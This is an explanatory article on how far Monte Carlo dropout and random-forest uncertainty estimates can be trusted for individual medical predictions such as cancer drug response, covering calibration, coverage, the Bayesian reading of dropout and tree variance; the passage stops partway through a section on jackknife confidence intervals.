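# Whether Monte Carlo dropout and random-forest uncertainty estimates can be trusted for individual medical predictions

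## What does it mean to give one patient's prediction an uncertainty?

Medical prediction models use a patient's measurements to estimate something, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant or the effect a drug will have on it. Uncertainty quantification adds a second number for how far off that estimate is likely to be. Two methods are common because they need little beyond an ordinary model. Monte Carlo dropout runs a trained neural network many times with random units switched off and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the disagreement among the trees can serve as the uncertainty. A forest can also be trained to predict the size of another model's errors.

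Cancer drug response is a good example of what an uncertainty estimate would have to do. Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026), in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, train models that take in the activity of 2,089 genes in a tumour's cells and a 128-digit code for a drug's chemical structure. The models predict how strongly the drug acts as a single value, called a point prediction. The error on that one case, called the residual, is the measured value minus the predicted value. Researchers usually report the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared residuals over a set of test cases.

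That average does not show how far off the prediction for one patient is likely to be. Suppose one model misses by 0.5 on each of 100 test patients, while another is exactly right on 96 and misses by 2.5 on the other four. Both have a mean squared error of 0.25, which does not identify the four patients whose predictions are wrong in the second model. Real errors vary a great deal between drugs and tumours, which is why Iversen and colleagues call the average a weak guide to any particular pair. In *Increasing trustworthiness of machine learning-based drug sensitivity prediction*, Rolli, Eckhart and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance, the overall correctness of a model, from reliability, the trust one can place in a specific prediction.

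### What the drug screens measure

Rolli and colleagues explain that there is too little patient data to train such models, so the models typically learn from cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing in culture. In a screen, researchers expose each cell line to each drug at several concentrations, compare cell survival with that of untreated cells, and fit a curve (usually S-shaped) through the results. Iversen and colleagues use a dataset from the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC) project, which holds 292,165 such results for 924 cell lines and 367 drugs.

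Researchers usually summarize the dose-response curve with one of two numbers. The IC50 is the concentration at which half of the cells survive, so a low IC50 means a potent drug. The area under the curve, or AUC, adds up the effect over the whole range of doses. The IC50 is the more common prediction target, but a weak drug may not kill half of the cells at any dose tested. In the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, another large public screen, 55% of the IC50 values equaled the highest concentration tested, so *Predicting cancer drug TARGETS* used the AUC for its validation instead.

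Both summaries are noisy. *Harmonization and integration of pharmacogenomics screens* (Chen, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) checked, for each drug that two screens share, whether the cell lines that ranked as sensitive in one screen also ranked as sensitive in the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement averaged 0.14 for IC50 and 0.29 for AUC. Some of the disagreement comes from different protocols rather than chance (one screen treats the cells for five days, the other for three). Whatever the cause, a model that reproduced one screen perfectly would score poorly against the other.

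In most of the evidence on this task, a "new patient" is a cell line grown in a dish, with all its data held back from training and used to test the model. In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) report that always predicting a drug's mean IC50, whatever the tumour, explains 67.5% of the variation in one large screen. Subtracting the average effects of each drug and each cell line leaves the variation that would distinguish one patient's best drug from another's. No model explained even 20% of that remaining variation in unseen cell lines.

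### Networks, trees and forests

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the known answers. When there are many weights and few training cases, many different settings of the weights will fit the training data almost perfectly but do worse on new data, which is called overfitting.

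Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout to keep a network's hidden units from relying on one another. During training, each hidden unit has a 50% chance of being dropped for each training case. After training, the full network makes the predictions, with its outgoing weights halved because twice as many units are active, so the same patient gets the same answer every time. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps dropping units at random during prediction. Hinton and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy, which they measured by errors in classifying digits, speech and images, rather than to measure uncertainty.

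A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the activity of a certain gene exceeds a threshold. At each step the algorithm picks the question that leaves the responses on each side as alike as possible. A new case follows the questions down to a final group, or leaf, and the prediction is the average response of the training cases there. The random forest, which Leo Breiman devised in 2001, grows many such trees and averages them:

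$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat{y}_j(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}_j(x)$ is the prediction of tree $j$ for inputs $x$, and $M$ is the number of trees. The trees differ because each one is trained on its own random resample of the training data, and each split can use only a random subset of the inputs. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) gives the standard software's defaults for predicting a continuous value as 500 trees, with a third of the inputs available at each split.

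Monte Carlo dropout and random forests are more alike than they look. Hinton and colleagues describe dropout as an extreme form of bagging, which means training many models on random selections of the data and averaging their predictions. Random forests also work this way. In both methods, one trained model contains many slightly different predictors, and measuring how much they disagree takes little computation. However, neither algorithm ties the amount of disagreement to the size of the error. For example, five hundred trees grown from the same few unrepresentative leukaemia samples can agree closely on a wrong answer.

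### Reading sigma

The predicted uncertainty of one case, sigma (σ), is read here as the standard deviation of its error. Suppose a model predicts 1.2 with a sigma of 0.5. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, the range 1.2 ± 1.645 × 0.5, or 0.38 to 2.02, is a 90% prediction interval, meaning it should contain the true value nine times in ten. If the laboratory then measures 2.0, the residual (the measured value minus the prediction) is 0.8, and the measurement falls inside the interval. This hardly tests sigma, because an error at least that large would occur 11% of the time if the true sigma were 0.5 and 42% of the time if it were 1. Nobody can check an uncertainty using only the patient it belongs to, so every check pools many cases, and the choice of which cases to pool matters a great deal.

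People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A prediction interval gives a range for this tumour's response, while a confidence interval gives a range for the average response of all tumours with the same inputs. Suppose a laboratory has measured 100 such tumours and their responses have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±0.2, while the 95% prediction interval for the next tumour is about ±2. With 10,000 tumours, the confidence interval would shrink to about ±0.02, but the prediction interval would still be about ±2.

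Confidence intervals can also be too narrow to show how uncertain a risk estimate is. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant for a fixed set of 100 patients, using 59,400 models at each of three training-set sizes. With 10,000 training cases (synthetic ones, modelled on real records), they first varied only the random draw of those cases, which is the variation a confidence interval captures. The middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates then spanned 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also varied the type of model, how the measurements were defined and handled, and the hospital behind the training data, the average span rose to 0.39, and for one patient it reached 0.99. The models remained about equally good at telling malignant tumours from benign ones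 across the whole group, but for a typical patient, 11% of them put the risk on the opposite side of the threshold for surgery from the majority.

Those models differed for want of knowledge about which model is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, although in the ovarian study a larger sample removed only the part that comes from the random draw. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or unmeasured causes. Two patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes, and more data of the same kind will not change that. When the two sources are independent, their variances add:

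$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} + \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}$$

In the 100-tumour example, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part, the uncertainty about the tumours' average, is 0.01. A method that captured only the epistemic part would miss nearly all of the uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a mutation might make some tumours resistant but leave no trace in gene activity. For a model given only gene activity, the resulting scatter is aleatoric. If the mutation is added to the inputs, the scatter becomes something the model can learn. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that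 uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more cases or more measurements per case.

Barreñada and colleagues also argue that a patient's estimated risk is the frequency of the event among people with the same recorded characteristics. Anyone belongs to countless such groups, so a different list of characteristics gives a different risk. Sigma likewise depends on the choice of inputs, so a patient has no single true uncertainty.

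### Three jobs for one number

Whether a sigma is good depends on how it will be used. A laboratory that can re-test a tenth of its predictions needs larger sigmas to go with larger errors, and the units don't matter. A doctor who wonders whether the error could be big enough to change the choice of drug needs an estimate of the error's size, in the units of the prediction. A hospital that has just changed its sequencing machine needs a flag for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

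An uncertainty estimate can easily be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. Multiplying every sigma by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the intervals far too wide. Giving every patient the same sigma, equal to the typical error, makes the size right on average but ranking impossible. Flagging unfamiliar cases is also a separate task, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar tumour by luck and wrong about a familiar type whose response is noisy.

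Experiments show the same separation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on a large image-recognition task in *probly*. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at picking out which of its predictions to withhold, but several methods, including groups of separately trained networks, clearly beat it at spotting unfamiliar kinds of image. In language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports little or no correlation between getting the size of the uncertainty right and separating correct answers from wrong ones. In drug-response prediction, Iversen and colleagues found that networks trained to output their own spread ranked errors well but responded little to a change in the data. Dropout and forests ranked errors less well but were better at signalling the change.

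### Right on average

When the size of an uncertainty estimate matters, the estimate must at least be calibrated, meaning that the stated uncertainty agrees with the errors that occur. For intervals, this is tested by measuring coverage, the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. A method is calibrated on average at the 90% level if its 90% intervals contain 90% of the true values.

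A method can achieve the right coverage without a useful model. If it gives every patient the range that holds the middle 90% of all recorded responses, coverage will be about 90% for new patients of the same sort. Researchers therefore also report sharpness, the average width of the intervals, and among methods with the right coverage they prefer the one with narrower intervals. *Efficient Normalized Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification for Anti-Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction* (Nolte, Ghosh and Pal, 2024) calls the same quantity efficiency and ranks it below coverage, since a narrow interval that misses too often is worse than a wide one.

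Coverage and sharpness are both averages, so they have the same problem as the mean squared error. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 500 have an easily predicted type of tumour and 500 have a difficult type. A method's 90% intervals contain the true value for 490 of the easy cases (98%) and 410 of the difficult ones (82%). Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the intended 90%. But 90 of the 100 misses are patients with the difficult type, whose risk of a miss is 18% rather than the stated 10%. Patients with the easy type get intervals wider than 90% coverage requires.

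Even without bad luck, a single fixed interval width produces 98% coverage in the easy group and 82% in the difficult one if errors follow a bell curve in both groups and spread 1.73 times as widely in the difficult one. Reaching 90% in both groups would require making the easy intervals 29% narrower and the difficult ones 23% wider, and the average interval would be slightly narrower. To do this, the method needs a sigma that is 1.73 times as large in the difficult group as in the easy one.

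The overall 90% is marginal coverage. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from the errors on held-out cases, guarantees this kind of coverage in its basic form. A single patient would want conditional coverage, the right rate among people with the same inputs. The total of 900 doesn't show whether coverage differs between groups. Finding a gap between tumour types requires splitting the patients by type and counting again, and gaps between groups that nobody thought to compare go unnoticed.

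## What does Monte Carlo dropout measure?

Monte Carlo dropout is cheap because it works on any network that someone has already trained with dropout. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, cite a review of 218 papers on medical image analysis in which it was the most common way to estimate uncertainty. For one patient, the procedure is:

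1. Enter the patient's measurements into the trained network.
2. Switch off each hidden unit with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and divide the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$ so that their total stays about the same.
3. Record the prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random choices until there are $T$ predictions.

The mean of these predictions serves as the patient's prediction, and their variance as the uncertainty:

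$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t \qquad\qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t-\hat{y})^2$$

Suppose five passes give 1.0, 1.3, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.1. The mean is 1.2, the variance is 0.032, and sigma, its square root, is 0.18.

Five passes are too few in practice. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a sigma from 10 passes is typically off by about 24%, one from 30 passes by 13%, and one from 1,000 passes by 2%. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, whose network outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and predicts their type, found that the average uncertainty over all test patients settled after 20 to 30 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Extra passes measure the spread of the network's outputs more exactly, but they don't bring that spread closer to the actual error in the patient's prediction.

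When a network predicts a class instead of a number, each pass gives a probability, and researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy. With two classes, entropy runs from 0 (certain) to 0.69 (both equally likely). Suppose two passes put the chance that a tumour carries a mutation at 90% and 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, but each pass has an entropy of 0.33. The difference of about 0.37 comes from disagreement between the passes and counts as epistemic. If both passes had given 50%, the whole 0.69 would count as aleatoric.

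### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the usual justification for reading this spread as uncertainty. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian treatment assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts with a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The patient's prediction is the average prediction over the posterior, and the spread around that average is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network.

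Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, each member is one set of weights with units switched off at random. Finding the closest member means minimizing

$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the simpler distribution, $p(\omega)$ for the prior, and $X$ and $Y$ for the training inputs and outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ.

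The first term is small when the randomly thinned networks fit the training data, which is what dropout training aims for. The second term keeps $q$ close to the prior. For a large network, it is roughly a penalty on the squares of the weights, which many networks already have as weight decay. With suitable constants, the two objectives are the same. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already carried out the approximate inference, and only needs to keep dropout on when making predictions to use it.

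The posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and with common settings its uncertainty is small near the training data and grows away from them. A sigma with this property would be large for a patient unlike those in the training data. Gal and Ghahramani tested for the property by training networks on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory and extending the predictions beyond the training period. The spread of the predictions increased with distance from the data in a network of ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit, but stayed bounded in a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off.

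### The noise term

The spread between passes is only part of the uncertainty that Gal and Ghahramani derived. Their full variance for a new case is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + s^2, \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

where $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, $N$ is the number of training cases, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $l$ is a length-scale that the user picks according to how quickly the outcome should vary with the inputs. The noise term is the aleatoric part, and some implementations leave it out.

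Omitting $1/\tau$ can make prediction intervals much too narrow. Suppose that repeated measurements of a drug's effect have a standard deviation of 1, and that dropout gives a sigma of 0.2, which correctly describes the network's own uncertainty. The true standard deviation of the error is then 1.02. A 90% prediction interval based on dropout alone would be ±0.33 and would contain the measured value only about 25% of the time. The omission does not change how patients rank by uncertainty, because $1/\tau$ is the same for everyone.

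Amouzou and Lee (2026), in *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three versions of the method on 100 simulated maps, each with 25,000 locations. Intervals from the dropout spread alone contained too few of the true values, and needed far more than the usual two standard deviations to compete with a standard Bayesian regression. A constant noise term helped, though coverage still varied. The best version had a second output for the noise at each location, $\sigma_a^2$, which the network learned by minimizing the average of

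$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma_a^2$$

Raising $\sigma_a$ reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the second term, so the best value matches the typical size of the error. This version's 95% intervals contained between 95.0% and 98.7% of the true values and were narrower than those of the Bayesian regression in ten of twelve settings. Amouzou and Lee had searched for settings that gave good intervals, so these figures show what a carefully tuned network can achieve.

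The noise term also matters for interpreting Gal and Ghahramani's own benchmark. They compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard datasets, using the log-likelihood, a score that is higher when a model gives more probability to the true values. Dropout scored highest on all ten, but they had tuned $\tau$ on validation data, so the score did not depend on the dropout spread alone. On Boston house prices, dropout scored −2.46, the better of the other two methods scored −2.57, and the same network with the dropout rate set to zero scored −2.59. Dropout helped there, but it also made the predictions more accurate, which raises the score too.

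### A network simple enough to solve

In one very simple network, it is possible to work out exactly what the spread depends on. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, did this by correcting and extending an earlier analysis by Ian Osband. Their network has a single layer of $K$ weights, and its output is the sum of the weights that dropout leaves switched on:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k w_k$$

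Each $d_k$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. There are no inputs, as if every patient had the same measurements, so the best possible prediction is $\bar{y}$, the mean of the training outcomes. Dropout pushes all the weights towards the same value $w$, because no unit can rely on any other being present. The number of active units then follows a binomial distribution, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = wK(1-p) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[f] = w^2Kp(1-p)$$

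Training chooses the $w$ that makes the average squared error as small as possible. This error is the variance of $f$ plus the squared distance between its mean and $\bar{y}$:

$$w^2Kp(1-p) + \big(wK(1-p)-\bar{y}\big)^2$$

The scatter of the outcomes around $\bar{y}$ adds a constant to the error, which makes no difference to the best $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\bar{y}}{K-Kp+p}$$

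and putting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{(K-Kp+p)^2}$$

For 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a mean outcome of 10, the dropout variance is 8,000 / 400.2², or about 0.05, and sigma is about 0.22. Verdoja and Kyrki trained this network on 3,200 outcomes with a noise standard deviation of 1, and again with a noise standard deviation of 10. They measured dropout variances of 0.058 and 0.076, an increase of less than a third, although the noise variance had risen a hundredfold. They attribute the differences from 0.05 to sampling noise. Slightly unequal weights may also have contributed, since they produce more variance than equal weights with the same total.

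A 90% interval from this sigma is ±0.37, which would contain the next outcome about 29% of the time in the first dataset and 3% in the second. Sigma is no better as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The standard error of the mean of 3,200 outcomes is 0.018 in the first dataset and 0.18 in the second, while the formula gives 0.22 for both.

The formula does not include the number of training cases. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error would fall to a tenth of its value, but sigma would stay at 0.22. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the dropout variance in this network does not.

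The variance depends on the dropout rate, which the user picks. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.05 to 0.20 and doubles the standard deviation. The variance also depends on the number of units. At a dropout rate of 0.2, it would be about 0.005 with 5,000 units instead of 500.

Sigma also grows in proportion to the size of the output. This is a problem for drug response, where researchers often predict the logarithm of the IC50. Changing the unit of concentration from micromolar to nanomolar adds 6.9 to every natural logarithm without changing anything about the tumour or the drug. A response of 1 becomes 7.9, and the variance in this network becomes 62 times as large.

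### How far this carries over to real networks

Verdoja and Kyrki's formula holds only for the one-layer network, so they ran experiments on larger, non-linear ones. On noise-free curves, the spread again grew with the height of the curve and with the dropout rate. On noisy data with a constant mean of 0.5, the result depended on whether the last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout never switches off. With a bias, training reduced all the weights to zero and stored the 0.5 in the bias. Every pass then gave the same answer, so the estimated uncertainty was zero however noisy the data were. Without a bias, the spread was constant at a given dropout rate and larger at higher rates.

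A bias in the last layer would absorb the change of units in the IC50 example, but sigma may then depend on how far a prediction lies from the value of that bias. Tumours with extreme predicted responses would tend to get a larger sigma than tumours with typical ones, regardless of how many similar tumours the network had seen.

The dependence on output size is strongest when dropout comes just before the last layer, and non-linear layers after the dropout can weaken it. Verdoja and Kyrki therefore suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely. This conflicts with the Bayesian argument, which calls for dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani explain in their appendix that using dropout in only some layers amounts to treating those layers as uncertain and the rest as known exactly.

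Experiments don't consistently show the effect of the dropout rate that the formula predicts. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty by the end of training, whereas the formula would make sigma 1.5 times as large at the higher rate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), which studies a network that reconstructs particle tracks, reports the same order of magnitude of uncertainty for all rates below 30% and concludes that the choice does not matter. This is limited evidence for that conclusion, because sigma can stay within the same order of magnitude and still change a 90% interval substantially. The one-layer formula predicts that sigma will slightly less than triple between rates of 5% and 30%. The tests also varied the rate only at prediction time, in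 a network trained at 10%.

Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried nine dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6 in the glioma network, and uncertainty generally rose with the rate for every task.

### A gap in the training data

An unfamiliar patient may differ from every training case but still lie between them, for example with a gene activity halfway between two well-studied groups. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this with artificial data. They drew 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, added a known amount of noise, and left out every point in the middle, between −0.5 and 0.5. They then fitted a network with Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they approximated by sampling the weights many times.

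The 95% bands of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and wide in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near them. Four networks trained from different random starting weights (seeds) gave different curves, but the band width was nearly constant in each. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the training region, the dropout network's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was no larger there than elsewhere.

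Contrary to the one-layer formula, the dropout variance increased when Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2. But it increased across the whole range, so the band still did not show where data were missing.

This seems to contradict the carbon dioxide experiment, where the ReLU network's spread grew away from the data. A likely explanation is that ReLU units produce larger outputs as the inputs become more extreme, so switching one off changes the prediction more. The outputs of tanh units level off, which would explain why the tanh network's spread stayed bounded. Inside a gap in the data, the inputs are not extreme, so neither kind of unit has unusually large outputs. If this is right, dropout can flag a patient whose measurements are extreme but may miss one with an unusual combination of ordinary measurements.

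Combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different seeds largely fixed the pattern. The networks' predictions were similar near the data and differed in the gap, so the combined band widened in the right places. The combined band resembled the Bayesian bands even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout, which suggests that the useful signal came from the differences between networks. This approach requires training several networks instead of one.

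These experiments are small. The curves had one or two inputs, compared with 2,089 gene activities in the drug-response models, and every network had two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.15. The smooth curve also suits a Gaussian process, which normally assumes smoothness. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. But the experiments do show that a network can fit its training data well and still have a dropout sigma that does not respond to missing data.

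### Is the method Bayesian?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They do not dispute that dropout training finds the best approximation to the posterior within a family of distributions, but they argue that even this approximation is poor.

A network with $P$ weights that dropout can switch on or off has $2^P$ thinned versions. Each version uses the same fitted weights with some set to zero, and dropout gives no probability to any other weight values. Le Folgoc and colleagues illustrate this with a curve built from ten bumps of different heights, for which they can calculate the exact posterior. Dropout allows 1,024 curves, one for each combination of bumps. None is the true curve, so the true curve gets a probability of zero, and the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the dropout distribution is infinite.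 The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for approximations built from Gaussian distributions.

The infinite divergence does not rule out useful estimates, because a limited set of models can still have a useful mean and variance. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation gives each point a tiny width, and any method that averages a finite number of models, including a random forest, also gives zero probability to all other models. The positions of the 1,024 curves are a more serious problem. The real posterior in this example has a single peak, while dropout has many separate ones, placed by setting fitted values to zero. These peaks would be arranged in the same way whichever curves the data made plausible.

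Le Folgoc and colleagues also interpret dropout as a change to the model. Each weight gets a switch that is off with prior probability $p$. Bayesian inference would use the data to update those probabilities, so that switches for well-supported weights were almost always on. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps drawing the switches from the prior. This fits the one-layer result, where the user's choice of $p$ sets the amount of randomness and more data doesn't reduce it.

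### Tuning and repairs

Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model is not calibrated and that its uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data. They recommend comparing each standard deviation with others from the same model. A standard deviation of 5 is a warning if most cases have values between 0.2 and 2, but it suggests relative confidence if most are between 10 and 15. On this view, the raw number needs further work before anyone can read it as the size of an error.

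The simplest repair is to choose the dropout rate on held-out data. Recent studies in several fields agree that this matters and disagree about the answer:

- For the glioma network, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues settled on 0.25 as the best compromise between accuracy and calibrated probabilities.
- Amouzou and Lee's best settings mostly had rates between 0.10 and 0.15, once the network also learned the noise.
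- *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) chose between 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for language models answering mathematics questions, using 100 held-out examples each time. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on the hardest set of questions than on the other two.
- In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), where models decide whether two records describe the same thing, the best rate was above 0.5 for most datasets, but no rate stood out clearly on the validation data.

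A hospital therefore cannot copy a dropout rate from a published model and expect sigma to be the right size. Raising the rate can help when sigma is too small, but it does not widen every interval equally. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) raised the rate above 0.1 in networks that predict the energy of materials, and uncertainties that had been too small moved closer to the actual errors. Uncertainty grew mostly for stretched materials, while for compressed ones both the uncertainty and the error barely changed.

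Training can also set the rate. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot directly adjust the probability of an on-off switch, so a variant called concrete dropout replaces each switch with a value that varies smoothly between off and on. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies it to a model of car-bumper crashes with 25 dropout layers, each of which learns its own rate. The data then influence the amount of randomness, and nobody has to choose a rate arbitrarily. But each layer still has only one rate, and the randomness still comes from switching units off, as *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. The same rates apply to every patient, so they offer no direct way to increase sigma for an unfamiliar one.

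Rescaling multiplies every sigma by the same factor, chosen so that the sigmas match the errors on held-out cases, without changing the network. In the one-layer example, the factor would be about 4.5 for the less noisy dataset and 45 for the noisier one. Choosing the factor by conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage. Rescaling corrects the average size of sigma but keeps the ratios between cases. In Djupskås and colleagues' experiment, the band would become wider everywhere but stay as flat as before.

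In *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026) compare the variance of a classifier's predicted probability with $m(1-m)$, the largest variance that a probability with mean $m$ can have, so that predictions near 0 or 1 are not automatically rated as certain. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on the passenger list of the *Titanic*. In the *Titanic* test, the median uncertainty rose from 0.026 to 2.0 when they fed the network data about forest fires. Adding noise to the passenger data cut accuracy from 78% to 63%, but the median uncertainty barely changed, rising to 0.028.

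Training several networks is the fix with the clearest support in Djupskås and colleagues' experiments, but it may help less on real patients. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared dropout in one network with five separately trained networks, and with five networks that also used dropout. None of the three methods was consistently best at identifying errors across four tasks. The test patients came from other collections of scans but had the same disease as the training patients, so the comparison provides little evidence about gaps in the training data, where separate networks should help most.

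The defence of Monte Carlo dropout that depends least on theory is that its spread can be useful even if it doesn't approximate a posterior. If wrong predictions tend to have a larger spread, a laboratory can use it to choose which cases to re-test. In the glioma study, dropout uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones on all four tasks. An error in the overall scale of the spread doesn't affect this use, but the spread's dependence on output size can, because it changes the order of the patients. It moves tumours with large predicted drug responses up the re-test list, which helps only if strong responses are also the hardest to predict.

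## What do random forests and models of residuals measure?

A random forest's "uncertainty" can mean at least four different numbers. Tree variance measures how much the trees' predictions differ. A confidence interval describes how much the forest's average would change with different training data. A prediction interval gives a range for the patient's own outcome, based on either the outcomes in the trees' leaves or the forest's errors on cases that some trees did not train on. A residual model, usually a separate forest, predicts the size of another model's errors. These numbers can differ widely for the same patient.

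### Tree variance

For a forest of $M$ trees, the tree variance is

$$s^2_{\text{tree}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\hat{y}_j(x)-\hat{y}(x)\big)^2$$

In *Large-scale evaluation of k-fold cross-validation ensembles for uncertainty estimation*, Dutschmann, Kinzel and colleagues (2023) call the spread of predictions across trees the default uncertainty measure for random forests, and they interpret this kind of spread as epistemic uncertainty. In their chemistry data, how well it ranked predictions by error depended mostly on the dataset.

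Suppose five trees predict how strongly a drug will act on a new tumour. Each tree averages the training outcomes in the leaf that the tumour reaches:

| Tree | Outcomes in the leaf | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.3, 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6, 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.4, 2.0, 2.7, 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.3, 2.8, 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.9, 1.2, 2.3, 2.6, 3.5 | 2.1 |

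The forest predicts 2.0, and the tree variance is 0.012, a standard deviation of about 0.11. Using that as sigma gives a 90% prediction interval from 1.82 to 2.18. The 25 outcomes in the table range from 0.5 to 3.5, and only two fall within the interval. The trees' predictions are close together because each tree averages a similar mix of weak and strong responses, which removes the scatter from its prediction.

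The variance of all 25 outcomes is 0.944, which is the average variance within a leaf (0.932) plus the tree variance (0.012). Tree variance is about 1% of the total here.

Leaf size largely determines how the total divides. Suppose the responses of similar tumours have a standard deviation of 1, and each tree's leaf holds $m$ independently picked responses. The trees' predictions then have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 1 for single-case leaves, 0.45 for leaves of five and 0.1 for leaves of a hundred. The error on a new tumour has a standard deviation of at least 1 in all three forests. (The table uses small leaves to keep the arithmetic short. Trees that agree to within 0.11 would normally have larger leaves.) Tree variance includes most of the aleatoric noise when leaves are tiny and almost none when they are large, so calling it epistemic is only reasonable for large leaves.

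Tree variance also does not capture any error that all the trees share. Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2021) explain in *RFpredInterval* that every tree grows by the same random process and tends to concentrate on the strongest part of the signal, so the whole forest can miss the rest. Forests also cannot extrapolate. If the strongest response in the training data is 3.5, no tree can predict more than 3.5, and the trees may all give nearly the same prediction, close to that limit, for a tumour whose true response is 6.

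### Confidence intervals for the forest's average

The jackknife is a standard way to measure how much an estimate depends on each data point. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, applied it to forests. Their infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of the forest's prediction as

$$\hat{V}_{IJ}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}_j\big(N_{ij},\,\hat{y}_j(x)\big)^2$$

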